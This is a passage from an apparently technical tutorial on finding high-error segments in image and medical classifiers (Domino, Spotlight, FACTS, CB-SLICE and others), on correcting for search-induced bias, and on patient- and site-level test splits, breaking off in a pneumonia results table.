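Segment discovery methods search the inputs themselves, such as chest scans or photographs, for segments with many errors. They usually turn each test example into an embedding, group the examples by similarity and error, and rank the groups by how badly the model does on them. The last step is to work out what the examples in each high-error group have in common, by looking at them or by generating a description.

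A useful group has a high error rate and is coherent, meaning its members share an attribute a person can name. Finding one requires grouping by both error and similarity, because error alone would just return the model's mistakes and similarity alone might return all the dark photographs, including those the model gets right.

### Clusters in the model's own features

Many methods take their embeddings from the model's last hidden layer, which holds the numbers (activations) from which the model computes its answer. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) explain why hidden segments should show up there. The answer is a fixed function of the activations, so the model's error rates on two subgroups of a class can differ only if their activations are distributed differently. A larger gap in error rates requires a larger difference between the distributions.

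In the invented test of 1,000 chest scans, the model recognised 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 30% of those without. If we used only its answers to guess which collapsed lungs had a drain, guessing "drain" whenever it answered "collapsed" and "no drain" otherwise, we would be right for 95% of those with a drain and 70% of those without. The last hidden layer determines the answer, so it contains at least this much information about drains.

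GEORGE, the method that Sohoni and colleagues built on this idea, clusters each class separately. It first compresses the activations to one or two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare subgroups that a model handles badly. GEORGE therefore splits the data more finely and discards clusters that seem spurious.

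GEORGE then uses the error in the worst cluster to estimate the error in the worst real subgroup. Across four image tasks, this estimate was on average less than half as far from the true figure as the overall error rate was. GEORGE also retrains the model to do well on its worst cluster. This cut the worst subgroup's error by 22% on average, compared with 51% when retraining used the true subgroup labels.

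d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region of high loss instead of dividing up all the data. An example with embedding *x* gets the weight

*k* = max(1 − τ|*x* − μ|², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes it narrower. Spotlight adjusts both to raise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum so that the region can't shrink to a few bad examples. To find another region, it reduces the losses of examples it has already covered and starts again.

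The researchers tried this on a network that classified faces by gender. Spotlight had no labels for age, race or pose, but it found separate regions containing side views, young children, shadowed or hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The individual faces with the highest losses showed no such pattern. Among product reviews, nearly all the highest-loss examples were mislabelled, while the first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish.

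The minimum region size can hide a rare segment. D'Eon and colleagues set it at 2% of the data for images. In a test set with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training data, waterbirds on land would make up only 1.2% of the images, so at least two-fifths of the weight in a region of the minimum size would have to come from other images.

### Domino

*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that can also describe the segments it finds. It uses embeddings that place pictures and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". For ordinary photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. For chest X-rays, the researchers trained similar networks on scans paired with radiologists' reports.

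Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping segments. Each segment has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model answers. The fitting procedure looks for the segments that maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*S*ⱼ) *P*(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) *P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ.

The index *i* runs over the examples and *j* over the segments. *P*(*S*ⱼ) is segment *j*'s share of the data, *z*ᵢ is example *i*'s embedding, *y*ᵢ is its true label and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction. The embeddings in each segment follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around that segment's centre.

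The weight γ determines how much labels and answers count compared with appearance. At γ = 0 the formula ignores errors and gives ordinary clustering. Suppose the model missed a collapsed lung in a scan that could belong to either of two equally large segments, and the scan's embedding fits the first 100 times better. In the first segment, half the scans show a collapse and the model answers "no collapse" for half. In the second, both shares are 90%. At γ = 1, labels and answers favour the second segment by a factor of 0.9²/0.5² = 3.24, which is less than 100, so the scan stays in the first. At γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 3.24¹⁰, or about 127,000, and the scan moves to the second. They advise lowering γ if the segments look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

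Using labels and the model's answers instead of the loss keeps different kinds of error apart. A missed collapse and a false alarm can have the same loss, but a model that relies on drains misses collapses on scans without a drain and raises false alarms on scans with one. To encourage this separation, Domino starts each segment with examples from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true label and model answer. It then alternates between assigning examples to the segments they fit and re-estimating each segment from its members.

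Domino fits 25 segments, many of which contain mostly correct answers. It keeps those in which the mix of answers differs most from the mix of labels, measured by the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. This rule can fail to select a segment whose errors are half misses and half false alarms, because the two mixes can be identical even if every answer is wrong. Starting from single cells makes such segments less likely.

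To describe a segment, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the segment's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the phrase would tend to name the class. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first for how much a picture shows a bird and the second for how much it shows water rather than land. If waterbirds average (1, 0.9) and the segment averages (1, 0), the difference is (0, −0.9). The phrase "land", at (0, −1), then scores 0.9, and "bird", at (1, 0), scores 0. Without the subtraction, "land" would score 0 and "bird" would score 1.

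A description can only include cues mentioned in the phrases the researchers supply. For one set of photographs, they made the phrases by putting each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia into "a photo of …". For medical data, they used passages from doctors' reports.

### A benchmark of planted segments

To measure how often such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one known segment in which the model did badly. They planted these segments by making a subgroup rare (1–10% of its class), creating a correlation between the label and another attribute (coefficient 0.2–0.8), or giving wrong labels to 1–30% of a subgroup. They counted a setting only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower in the planted segment.

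| Cause of the errors | Photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain recordings | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 177 | 15 | 10 | 202 |
| Correlation | 520 | 176 | 10 | 706 |
| Wrong labels | 287 | 30 | 10 | 327 |
| All | 984 | 221 | 30 | 1,235 |

Domino found the planted segment in only 36% of the settings, but earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's first-choice description named the segment, exactly or by a synonym, for 35% of rare subgroups, 41% of correlations and 39% of wrongly labelled subgroups.

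The 36% may understate what Domino finds, because a trained model can have weak spots that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. The researchers therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted segment were random, and results were often better. However, their main score, precision at 10, is the share of the ten examples placed most firmly in a group that belong to the planted segment. This score is generous because it uses the group that matches best, which a tester who doesn't know the answer couldn't pick out. A later user study of Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, tested whether people can use such groups.

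### Why the confusion matrix works for shortcuts

The most important result for shortcuts is that a much simpler method, splitting the data by cell of the confusion matrix, beat Domino's mixture model on photographs with planted correlations. It also did well on correlations in chest X-rays and brain recordings.

A model that relies on a cue makes its errors where the cue misleads. In the set of cow and camel photographs, the model that classifies by the ground alone labels every cow on sand a camel, so the cell for cows labelled "camel" contains all 50 cows on sand and nothing else. No clustering could improve on that, and a poor one could split those cows by something irrelevant, such as coat colour.

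The split is less clean if the model relies only partly on the cue. In the invented chest test, 28 of the 36 collapsed lungs that the model missed had no drain. Ten scans picked at random from that cell would include about eight without a drain, although only 20% of all collapsed lungs lack one. The false alarms are less revealing, because only 12 of the 51 (24%) show a drain. But only about 1% of the scans that the model correctly cleared show one, so someone who compared the two cells would probably notice the difference.

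The cells are less informative for rare or wrongly labelled subgroups, because a subgroup's errors are mixed with all the other errors of the same kind. On photographs with these two types of subgroup, Domino's mixture model had an average precision at 10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method, GEORGE.

The choice of embedding shows a similar pattern. Across the trained models for photographs, CLIP embeddings gave nearly 15 points more precision than the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller on correlations, and on chest X-rays with planted correlations the classifier's activations were competitive with the outside embeddings. A model that relies on drains has to encode drains or something that accompanies them, but a model needn't encode what sets a rare subgroup apart. For example, a classifier that has seen few photographs taken at night may do badly on them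 without having learned any clear feature for darkness. Sohoni and colleagues' argument guarantees only as much separation as there is difference in error, and in this benchmark that difference could be as little as 10 points.

Someone who suspects a shortcut should start by comparing the cells of the confusion matrix on held-out data, which requires no extra model. Clustering is more useful when a cell contains several kinds of error, or when its examples have nothing obvious in common.

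### Amplifying the correlation first

When a model has learned both the cue and the core feature, examples where the two conflict may not stand out in the model's own features. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) proposes training a second model that relies more heavily on the cue, then using it to search for segments.

They do this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from memorising exceptions. They also sample the classes equally, because otherwise the model might learn to always predict the most common label.

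The researchers choose the penalty without using labels for the cue. For each candidate, they take the model at its peak training accuracy and record the probability it gives to each example's correct label. They then choose the penalty for which these probabilities vary most within a class. If 95% of a class is aligned and gets a probability of 1, while the other 5% gets 0, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A model that fits every example perfectly has a variance of 0.

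The researchers tested this on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. In the version with the strongest correlation, an ordinary model fitted nearly all the conflicting examples, so the gap in its training accuracy between aligned and conflicting examples was 0.001. The gap for the amplified model was 0.23.

FACTS then fits a separate mixture model to each class of a validation set. It groups examples by their CLIP embeddings and the amplified model's logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Logits carry more information than the predicted class alone, since a conflicting example may have an unusually low score for its class even when the model classifies it correctly.

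FACTS only matched Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA, where both had a precision at 10 of 1.0 and 0.9 respectively. NICO++ was harder, because each of its six classes usually appears in one setting and has five conflicting segments. FACTS scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on it, depending on the strength of the correlation, and Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27. For the bird class, where grass was the misleading cue, FACTS found separate groups that the researchers could describe as birds on water, where the model was 21% accurate, and birds at sunset (22%). It also found a group of birds on grass (100%).

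Most of the improvement came from the amplified model's logits. With the strongest correlation, the logits alone gave a precision of 0.58, CLIP embeddings alone gave 0.38, and the two together gave 0.62. This fits the earlier finding that a model that relies on a cue works well for finding examples that conflict with that cue.

Recall was much lower. When Yenamandra and colleagues extended each group until it was as large as the true segment, it contained on average 34% of the segment's members, compared with 15% for Domino. FACTS also assumes that no image contains more than one spurious attribute. Because amplification changes the model, the original model might perform well on a group that FACTS finds. A tester still has to measure its errors in each group.

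### Segments made of named concepts

A description from CLIP reflects the features CLIP detects in a segment's pictures, which may not be the features that misled the classifier. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first estimates whether each concept on a named list, such as "medium size" or "lake background", is present, and then computes the label from those estimates alone. A person can change one estimate and see whether the label changes.

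CB-SLICE looks only at validation examples that the model misclassified. It first selects the concepts that have the most influence on the answer in each class. If *ĉ* is the estimated probability that a concept is present, its score for one example is

*T* = (1 − *ĉ*) *D*(*ŷ*₀ ‖ *ŷ*) + *ĉ* *D*(*ŷ*₁ ‖ *ŷ*).

Here *ŷ* is the model's original set of label probabilities, and *ŷ*₀ and *ŷ*₁ are the probabilities after someone sets the concept to absent or present. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weights favour concepts that the model is unsure about. If *ĉ* is 0.99, setting the concept to present changes almost nothing, and the large change from setting it to absent has a weight of only 0.01. A concept that the model gets confidently wrong can therefore score low.

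The second step clusters the misclassified examples by their logits for the selected concepts. Two extra loss terms favour segments whose members share both their true concepts and the model's estimates of them. The third step names the segment by changing one concept at a time and finding which changes do most to move examples out of it. The output also shows whether the model estimated each of these concepts correctly.

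The table gives precision at 10 for models whose concept part was trained first. HiBug2 is Chen and colleagues' search over machine-generated attributes. In MetaShift, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of the pairs of ones are red.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
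| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The comparison gives CB-SLICE an advantage, because its concept labels already included the cues that the other methods had to discover, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. The results still show that CB-SLICE can pick out the relevant concepts from a long list, which for Waterbirds had 112 concepts for the birds alone.

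These results also depend heavily on the data. Domino scored 1.0 on Waterbirds in the tests by Yenamandra and colleagues but 0.53 when Konforti and colleagues applied it to an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where conflicting examples are rare. A high precision at 10 is impressive only if the segment is rare, and in the standard test set half the waterbirds are on land. If we sorted those waterbirds at random into 36 groups, the number FACTS uses for each class, and took ten from each, the best group would have at least eight of its ten on land about 87% of the time.

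CB-SLICE's explanations can reveal cues beyond the one researchers planted. In one segment of Waterbirds, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after misjudging them as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% among those with a lake behind them. The model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds pictured against water, so the background alone doesn't explain these errors.

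In other segments, the model estimated all the highlighted concepts correctly but still gave the wrong label. This happened with pairs of ones that weren't red, which were rare in training. The two kinds of failure need different repairs, because better concept estimates would fix only the first.

Few deployed models have a concept bottleneck, and training one requires concept labels that cover the possible causes of failure. If a developer trains a separate bottleneck model just to analyse the data, the segments it finds may not be the ones where the deployed model fails.

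### Objects within images, and models behind an interface

Most of these methods assume one label per image. An object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises, can find nine bicycles in a street scene and miss the tenth. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses each object separately. A language model proposes causes of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which takes both images and text, scores how well each object matches each proposed cause. GH-ESD keeps a proposed cause if the detector's error rate rises with this score.

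To test the method, three researchers wrote 42 descriptions of failures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching them to errors in about 12,000 images. On the detection part of this benchmark, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, and listed 102 segments instead of 3,666. However, the benchmark is cleaner than real data because the researchers replaced every error outside the chosen segments with the correct answer.

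Outside auditors may be able to see only a model's output probabilities. In *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the picture for a chosen class. The language model then revises the description to raise the score, for up to 1,000 rounds. For Waterbirds, this process found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, water and marine animals often triggered the class "snorkel" when no snorkel was present.

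The researchers used the descriptions to sort the Waterbirds training images into groups and retrained the classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels. Retraining requires the training images, although the search for cues does not. Each round of the search takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full search can take over four hours per class. UNBOX also works less well on cues that are hard to put into words, such as the texture of the foliage behind howler monkeys. Because UNBOX generates its own images, it shows what raises a class's score but not how often the classifier gets real examples wrong.

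### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used segment discovery to investigate why chest X-ray classifiers did better for men on some diseases and for women on others, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Earlier studies had left this question open. One proposed explanation was anatomy, but an earlier study had dismissed breast shadows as the cause.

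Their method clusters scans by the classifier's own features, handling scans with and without the disease separately. To compress the features, it adds a layer of 128 numbers to the classifier and trains only that layer on the original task, which should preserve the information that matters for the answers. It then ranks the clusters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend on a threshold.

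For collapsed lungs, the best and worst clusters differed in how many scans showed a chest drain, the cue that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had identified. Olesen and colleagues then checked the drains directly in CXR14 and CheXpert. The classifier gave higher probabilities of a collapse to patients with drains, whatever their sex and whether or not they had one. Its Brier scores were worse for collapsed lungs without a drain and for patients who had a drain but no collapse. (The paper's description of the clusters gives the opposite pattern, apparently by mistake.)

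Among the CheXpert patients whose scans were labelled for drains, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women without a collapsed lung. Among those with a collapsed lung, the shares were nearly equal, at 50.5% for men and 50.2% for women.

This difference alone can produce a gap in AUC. The invented classifier from the discussion of thresholds scores healthy lungs 0.2 and collapsed ones 0.4, and adds 0.3 for a drain. It ranks a pair of patients wrongly only when the collapsed lung has no drain and the healthy one does. This happens in 0.495 × 0.230 = 11.4% of pairs for men and 0.498 × 0.147 = 7.3% for women. The AUC is therefore 0.886 for men and 0.927 for women, although the classifier doesn't use the patient's sex.

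To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared the AUCs for men and women in CheXpert over ten random splits of the data. With drains at their natural frequency, the difference was significant (*p* < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in both sexes, it no longer was (*p* > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap, though a smaller difference could remain undetected. Other illnesses also differed between the best and worst clusters, and some of the drain labels came from people without medical training.

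The researchers repeated the search for atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung loses its air. They noticed heart monitor cables while looking through the best and worst clusters, and labelled 100 scans from each cluster to check.

| | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The classifier did badly on healthy patients with cables and did better on sick patients with cables than on sick patients without them, as we would expect if it treated cables as a sign of disease. Finding this took only 400 labels, because the clusters showed where to look. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis too, but they didn't report a test with equal numbers of cables, so the evidence is weaker than for drains.

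## Whether a discovered segment is real

A search reports the segments with the highest error rates, and some of those rates are high only by chance. Suppose a tester has 100 separate segments of 50 examples each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every one. A typical segment will contain five errors, but the worst of the 100 will contain about 11 on average, an error rate of 22%. If the tester collects 50 new examples from that segment, the model will get about five wrong, or 10%.

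An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for the search that found the segment, so it can exclude the true error rate, as the Wilson interval of 13% to 35% does here for 11 errors in 50.

Medical statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) explains that analysts who search a drug trial's data for the patients whom the treatment harms most will overestimate that harm if they measure it in the same data.

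### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to search for segments in one part of the data and measure their error rates in another. The second part wasn't used to choose the segments, so the error rates measured there aren't inflated by the search. But splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step.

A tester who can't spare the data can require stronger evidence for each segment. In the example, a segment with a true error rate of 10% has a 2.5% chance of showing ten or more errors. A test at the usual 5% level would flag any segment with that many errors, which gives two or three false alarms among the 100. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.05%. A segment then needs at least 14 errors to be flagged, and the chance of even one false alarm is below 3%.

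But a threshold this strict misses real problems. A segment with a true error rate of 25% would reach 14 errors only 36% of the time. If the tester had found that segment in other data and then run a single test on 50 fresh examples, the threshold would be 10 errors, which the segment would reach 84% of the time.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged segments rather than the chance of any false alarm. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the segments by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if nothing were wrong. With *m* segments and a tolerated share *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the first *k* segments. For 100 segments and a *q* of 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and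 so on. If the four smallest *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.0035 and the rest exceed 0.1, the procedure flags four segments, while Bonferroni at the same 10% level would flag one.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the stricter standard to certify that a model works for a group and the false discovery rate to flag possible problems, because a wrong certificate is worse than a needless flag. They applied the false discovery rate to COMPAS, the criminal-risk score that DivExplorer had searched, to find groups with a false-positive rate more than five points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. DivExplorer had picked out young men with several prior offences in much the same data, so the link with youth is less likely to be a chance finding.

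Slice Finder corrects for the number of tests as it searches, with a method called α-investing. Chung and colleagues give the program an allowance for error, which each test reduces and each significant result partly restores. Other programs have weaker safeguards. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) describes a search that tested 63,861 segments of census data, each at a threshold of 0.01, and reported 303 on which the model did significantly worse. If the model did equally well on every segment, hundreds would still pass that threshold by chance. The 303 exclude segments inside other significant ones, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the number of significant segments is weak evidence that any particular one is real.

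A minimum segment size also helps, because observed error rates vary more in small segments. If the true error rate is 10% in every segment, the worst of 100 segments will show an error rate of about 30% with 20 examples per segment, 22% with 50, and 16% with 200. But a high minimum, like SliceLine's default, can exclude the rare examples that conflict with the shortcut.

León and Anderson offer a correction that needs no second dataset. They randomly reweight the patients many times, repeat the subgroup search each time, and measure how far the selected subgroup's new estimate exceeds its original one. The average excess is roughly how much the search inflates the estimate for the subgroup it selects. They subtract this average from the original estimate, along with a smaller adjustment for the subgroup originally selected.

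### Groups made of failures

These corrections work when a fixed rule, such as "women over 60", defines the segment. Many segment discovery methods also use the model's errors to group examples, which creates a different bias. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A method could return just the 10% that the model got wrong. Every photograph in that group would show a zebra with a person, so the model would seem to be 0% accurate on such photographs.

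A larger test set doesn't fix this, since it only adds more misclassified zebras. Splitting the data doesn't fix it either if the method assigns the second part to segments in the same way. Domino, for example, uses the model's answer to each example when assigning it to a segment, so it could group the new failures together just as it did the old ones.

### What people conclude from a segment

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw true conclusions from such segments. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and planted no errors in it. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they collected segments of photographs from three sources, including Domino and a random draw of misclassified images.

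The third was PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced. PlaneSpot compresses the model's features to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

Each source supplied four segments per object, 60 in all. The 15 participants, all computing students with some knowledge of machine learning, each saw 12 segments without knowing their source. For each segment, they looked at 20 images with the errors marked, described a group on which the model does badly, and selected the images that matched the description. This produced 180 hypotheses, three per segment.

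To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of that object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched, without knowing which source the hypothesis came from or whether the model had got the images right. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". They scored only the 136 hypotheses for which they found at least 15 matching images.

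These hypotheses were correct 35% of the time when participants had seen random errors, 49% when they had seen PlaneSpot's segments and 73% when they had seen Domino's. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its segments were wrong by this standard, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

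The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found and compared the images. CLIP tends to return clear, typical views, which are easier for a model. The detector found the broccoli in 88% of the images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in 58% of all the broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore also compared the matching images with every image of the object, and repeated that comparison using images that matched the description better than they matched the object's name alone.

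| Images shown | Main check | Compared with all images | Alternative image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The three sources rank in the same order in every column, and this ranking is more trustworthy than any single figure. All the images came from the test set the algorithms had already searched, so none of these checks is fully independent of the search.

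### Coherence and correctness

Researchers have often judged segments by their coherence, assuming that if people can easily describe a group, the model fails on it. Participants found the algorithms' segments more coherent. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 8.8 for random errors.

But how well a description fitted the images didn't predict whether it was correct. Among the descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two algorithms. With only about 85 descriptions, the study could have missed a modest link, but its results don't support using a good fit as a substitute for checking.

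Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is the bias in the zebra example. The algorithms look for high-error sets, so they may pick out the failures within a group and make the whole group look worse than it is. A person can then describe the 20 images correctly but be wrong about how the model performs on the whole group.

All three viewers gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the algorithms' segments, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A developer who asks one colleague to name a segment may therefore get a description that another colleague wouldn't recognise. The viewers were students looking at photographs, so the study doesn't show whether doctors looking at scans would agree more or less often.

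### What planted segments can show

Most comparisons of these methods avoid human judgement by planting segments and counting how many each method recovers. Plumb and colleagues object that in earlier benchmarks of this kind, including Domino's, only some of a model's weak spots are known, so the benchmarks can't measure false alarms. Domino's benchmark also planted one segment per model, which makes the task easier.

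SpotCheck, the researchers' own benchmark, uses artificial images of coloured shapes, and the model must detect whether a square is present. Each model has one to three planted segments, defined by combinations of five to seven features. Because the researchers control everything in the images, they can confirm that the model does well outside those segments and count false alarms. A planted segment counts as found if a method's groups together cover at least 80% of it, counting only groups in which at least 80% of the images belong to the segment.

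PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted segments, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. Fewer than one in ten of the groups they returned were false alarms. All the methods did worse as the number of planted segments rose, often because they merged two segments into one. On COCO photographs, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino 38%, even though the researchers had lowered both thresholds to 50%. The researchers couldn't count false alarms on the photographs.

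The researchers planted each segment by giving all its training images the wrong label, which also limits what the results mean. When they mislabelled only 30% of the images, the model learned the intended weak spots in 5 of 50 trials, and when they left the segment out of training, it never did. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that natural weak spots may differ from the planted ones. Shortcuts can differ from them because a model can learn a shortcut from perfectly labelled data.

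Benchmarks like these are useful for comparing methods and finding where they fail, but they don't show how far to trust a segment from a real model. PlaneSpot did better than Domino on the planted segments in photographs, but people who saw Domino's segments were right more often about natural errors. Neither difference is conclusive.

Later researchers have adopted the benchmark but still disagree about whether error segments have a ground truth. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) tests its method on both SpotCheck and Domino's benchmark. Chen and colleagues go further than Plumb and colleagues and argue that error segments have no ground truth, since people define and label attributes differently. Konforti and colleagues still score methods by how well they recover known segments.

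### The resampling test

A better check is to describe the segment in words, collect new examples that fit the description, and measure the error again. The description has to be clear enough for someone to apply without seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, they can again pick examples because the model got them wrong.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues ran this test on automatically generated descriptions of Domino's segments in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). They searched a collection of five billion web images and labelled the first 50 that fitted each description. They left out descriptions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object, which were 33% of those from one captioning program and 62% of those from another. On the rest, a strong image classifier failed 7–9% of the time. It failed on only 10% of the images for one coherent description, of a woman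 sitting on a chair holding a broom.

Gao and colleagues' claim that Domino's failure rates are close to the baseline depends on which baseline is used. The classifier failed on 11.5% of the original test images, under a looser definition of failure, and on 1.3% of web images that the researchers found with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". The second baseline is fairer because its images came from the same source as those found with Domino's descriptions, and it shows that Domino's descriptions found somewhat harder images. They were still far less useful than descriptions from AdaVision, the researchers' own tool, which found images that the classifier failed on 28% of the time. AdaVision's users see how the model does on new images as they search and can revise a description if the failures don't recur, so they carry out much of the resampling test as they work.

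A segment is easiest to test when its description comes first, because anyone can then look for new examples that match it. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) labels images with tags and looks for combinations of tags on which accuracy drops. One model recognised apes 86% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the ape was black, hanging and on a branch. The accuracy drops generally also appeared in unseen images with the same tags. They carried over best when the search had required large groups and large drops, though it then found fewer groups.

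The comparison group should come from the same kind of search, as the broccoli figures show. It also helps to check, as GH-ESD does, that errors become more common as examples fit the description better. Zhang and colleagues require a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5.

In medicine there may be no large pool of extra images to search, so a tester has to set scans aside before the search and label them afterwards. The finding about chest drains passes most of this test because researchers checked it across whole datasets, but the finding about heart monitor cables hasn't passed yet because the counts cover only the best and worst clusters. Even when a segment passes, its errors may come from something that accompanies the cue, and only an experiment that changes the cue can rule that out.

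## Testing on groups and sites left out of training

To check whether a model has specialised to the patients, hospitals or scanners that supplied its training data, testers use a grouped split, which keeps all the examples from each patient, hospital or other chosen unit on the same side of the split. A random split can't reveal this specialisation, because the same units supply both the training and test data. If the score is much lower on the grouped split than on a random one, the model has probably learned something specific to the units it trained on. Researchers call the test external validation when the held-out data come from institutions or populations that supplied no training data.

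### Splitting by patient

A brain scan is a stack of images, and many networks classify one slice at a time. If each scan has ten slices and a random fifth of all slices go into the test set, almost every test slice will come from a brain that also has slices in the training data. The chance that a given test slice does not is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A network can then score well by recognising the brain and repeating the label it memorised.

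Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this inflates scores. They trained networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, and split the data either by person or by slice. The table gives the test accuracy of one of their three networks.

| Data | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
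|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 200 | 66% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's, smaller samples | 34 | 54% | 99% |
| Parkinson's | 200 | 47% | 94% |
| Parkinson's, one clinic | 34 | 43% | 98% |
| Alzheimer's scans with random labels | 200 | 49% | 95% |

The researchers assigned the labels in the last row at random, so there was no disease to detect, and any accuracy above 50% came from recognising individuals. An earlier study had reported 96.25% accuracy on the first dataset, and its published code helped confirm that it had split the data by slice. The networks of Yagis and colleagues overfitted heavily, so better training might raise the scores in the person column and narrow the gap.

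*Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images* (2023) found the same problem with lung scans. Even shallow networks did about as well as leading detectors when the data were split by slice, but every network did much worse when the data were split by person. The problem may still be common. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans, and that such studies seldom reported splitting by person.

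### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Splitting by patient still leaves the same hospitals in both the training and test sets. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They tested each network on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The table shows the AUCs.

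| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
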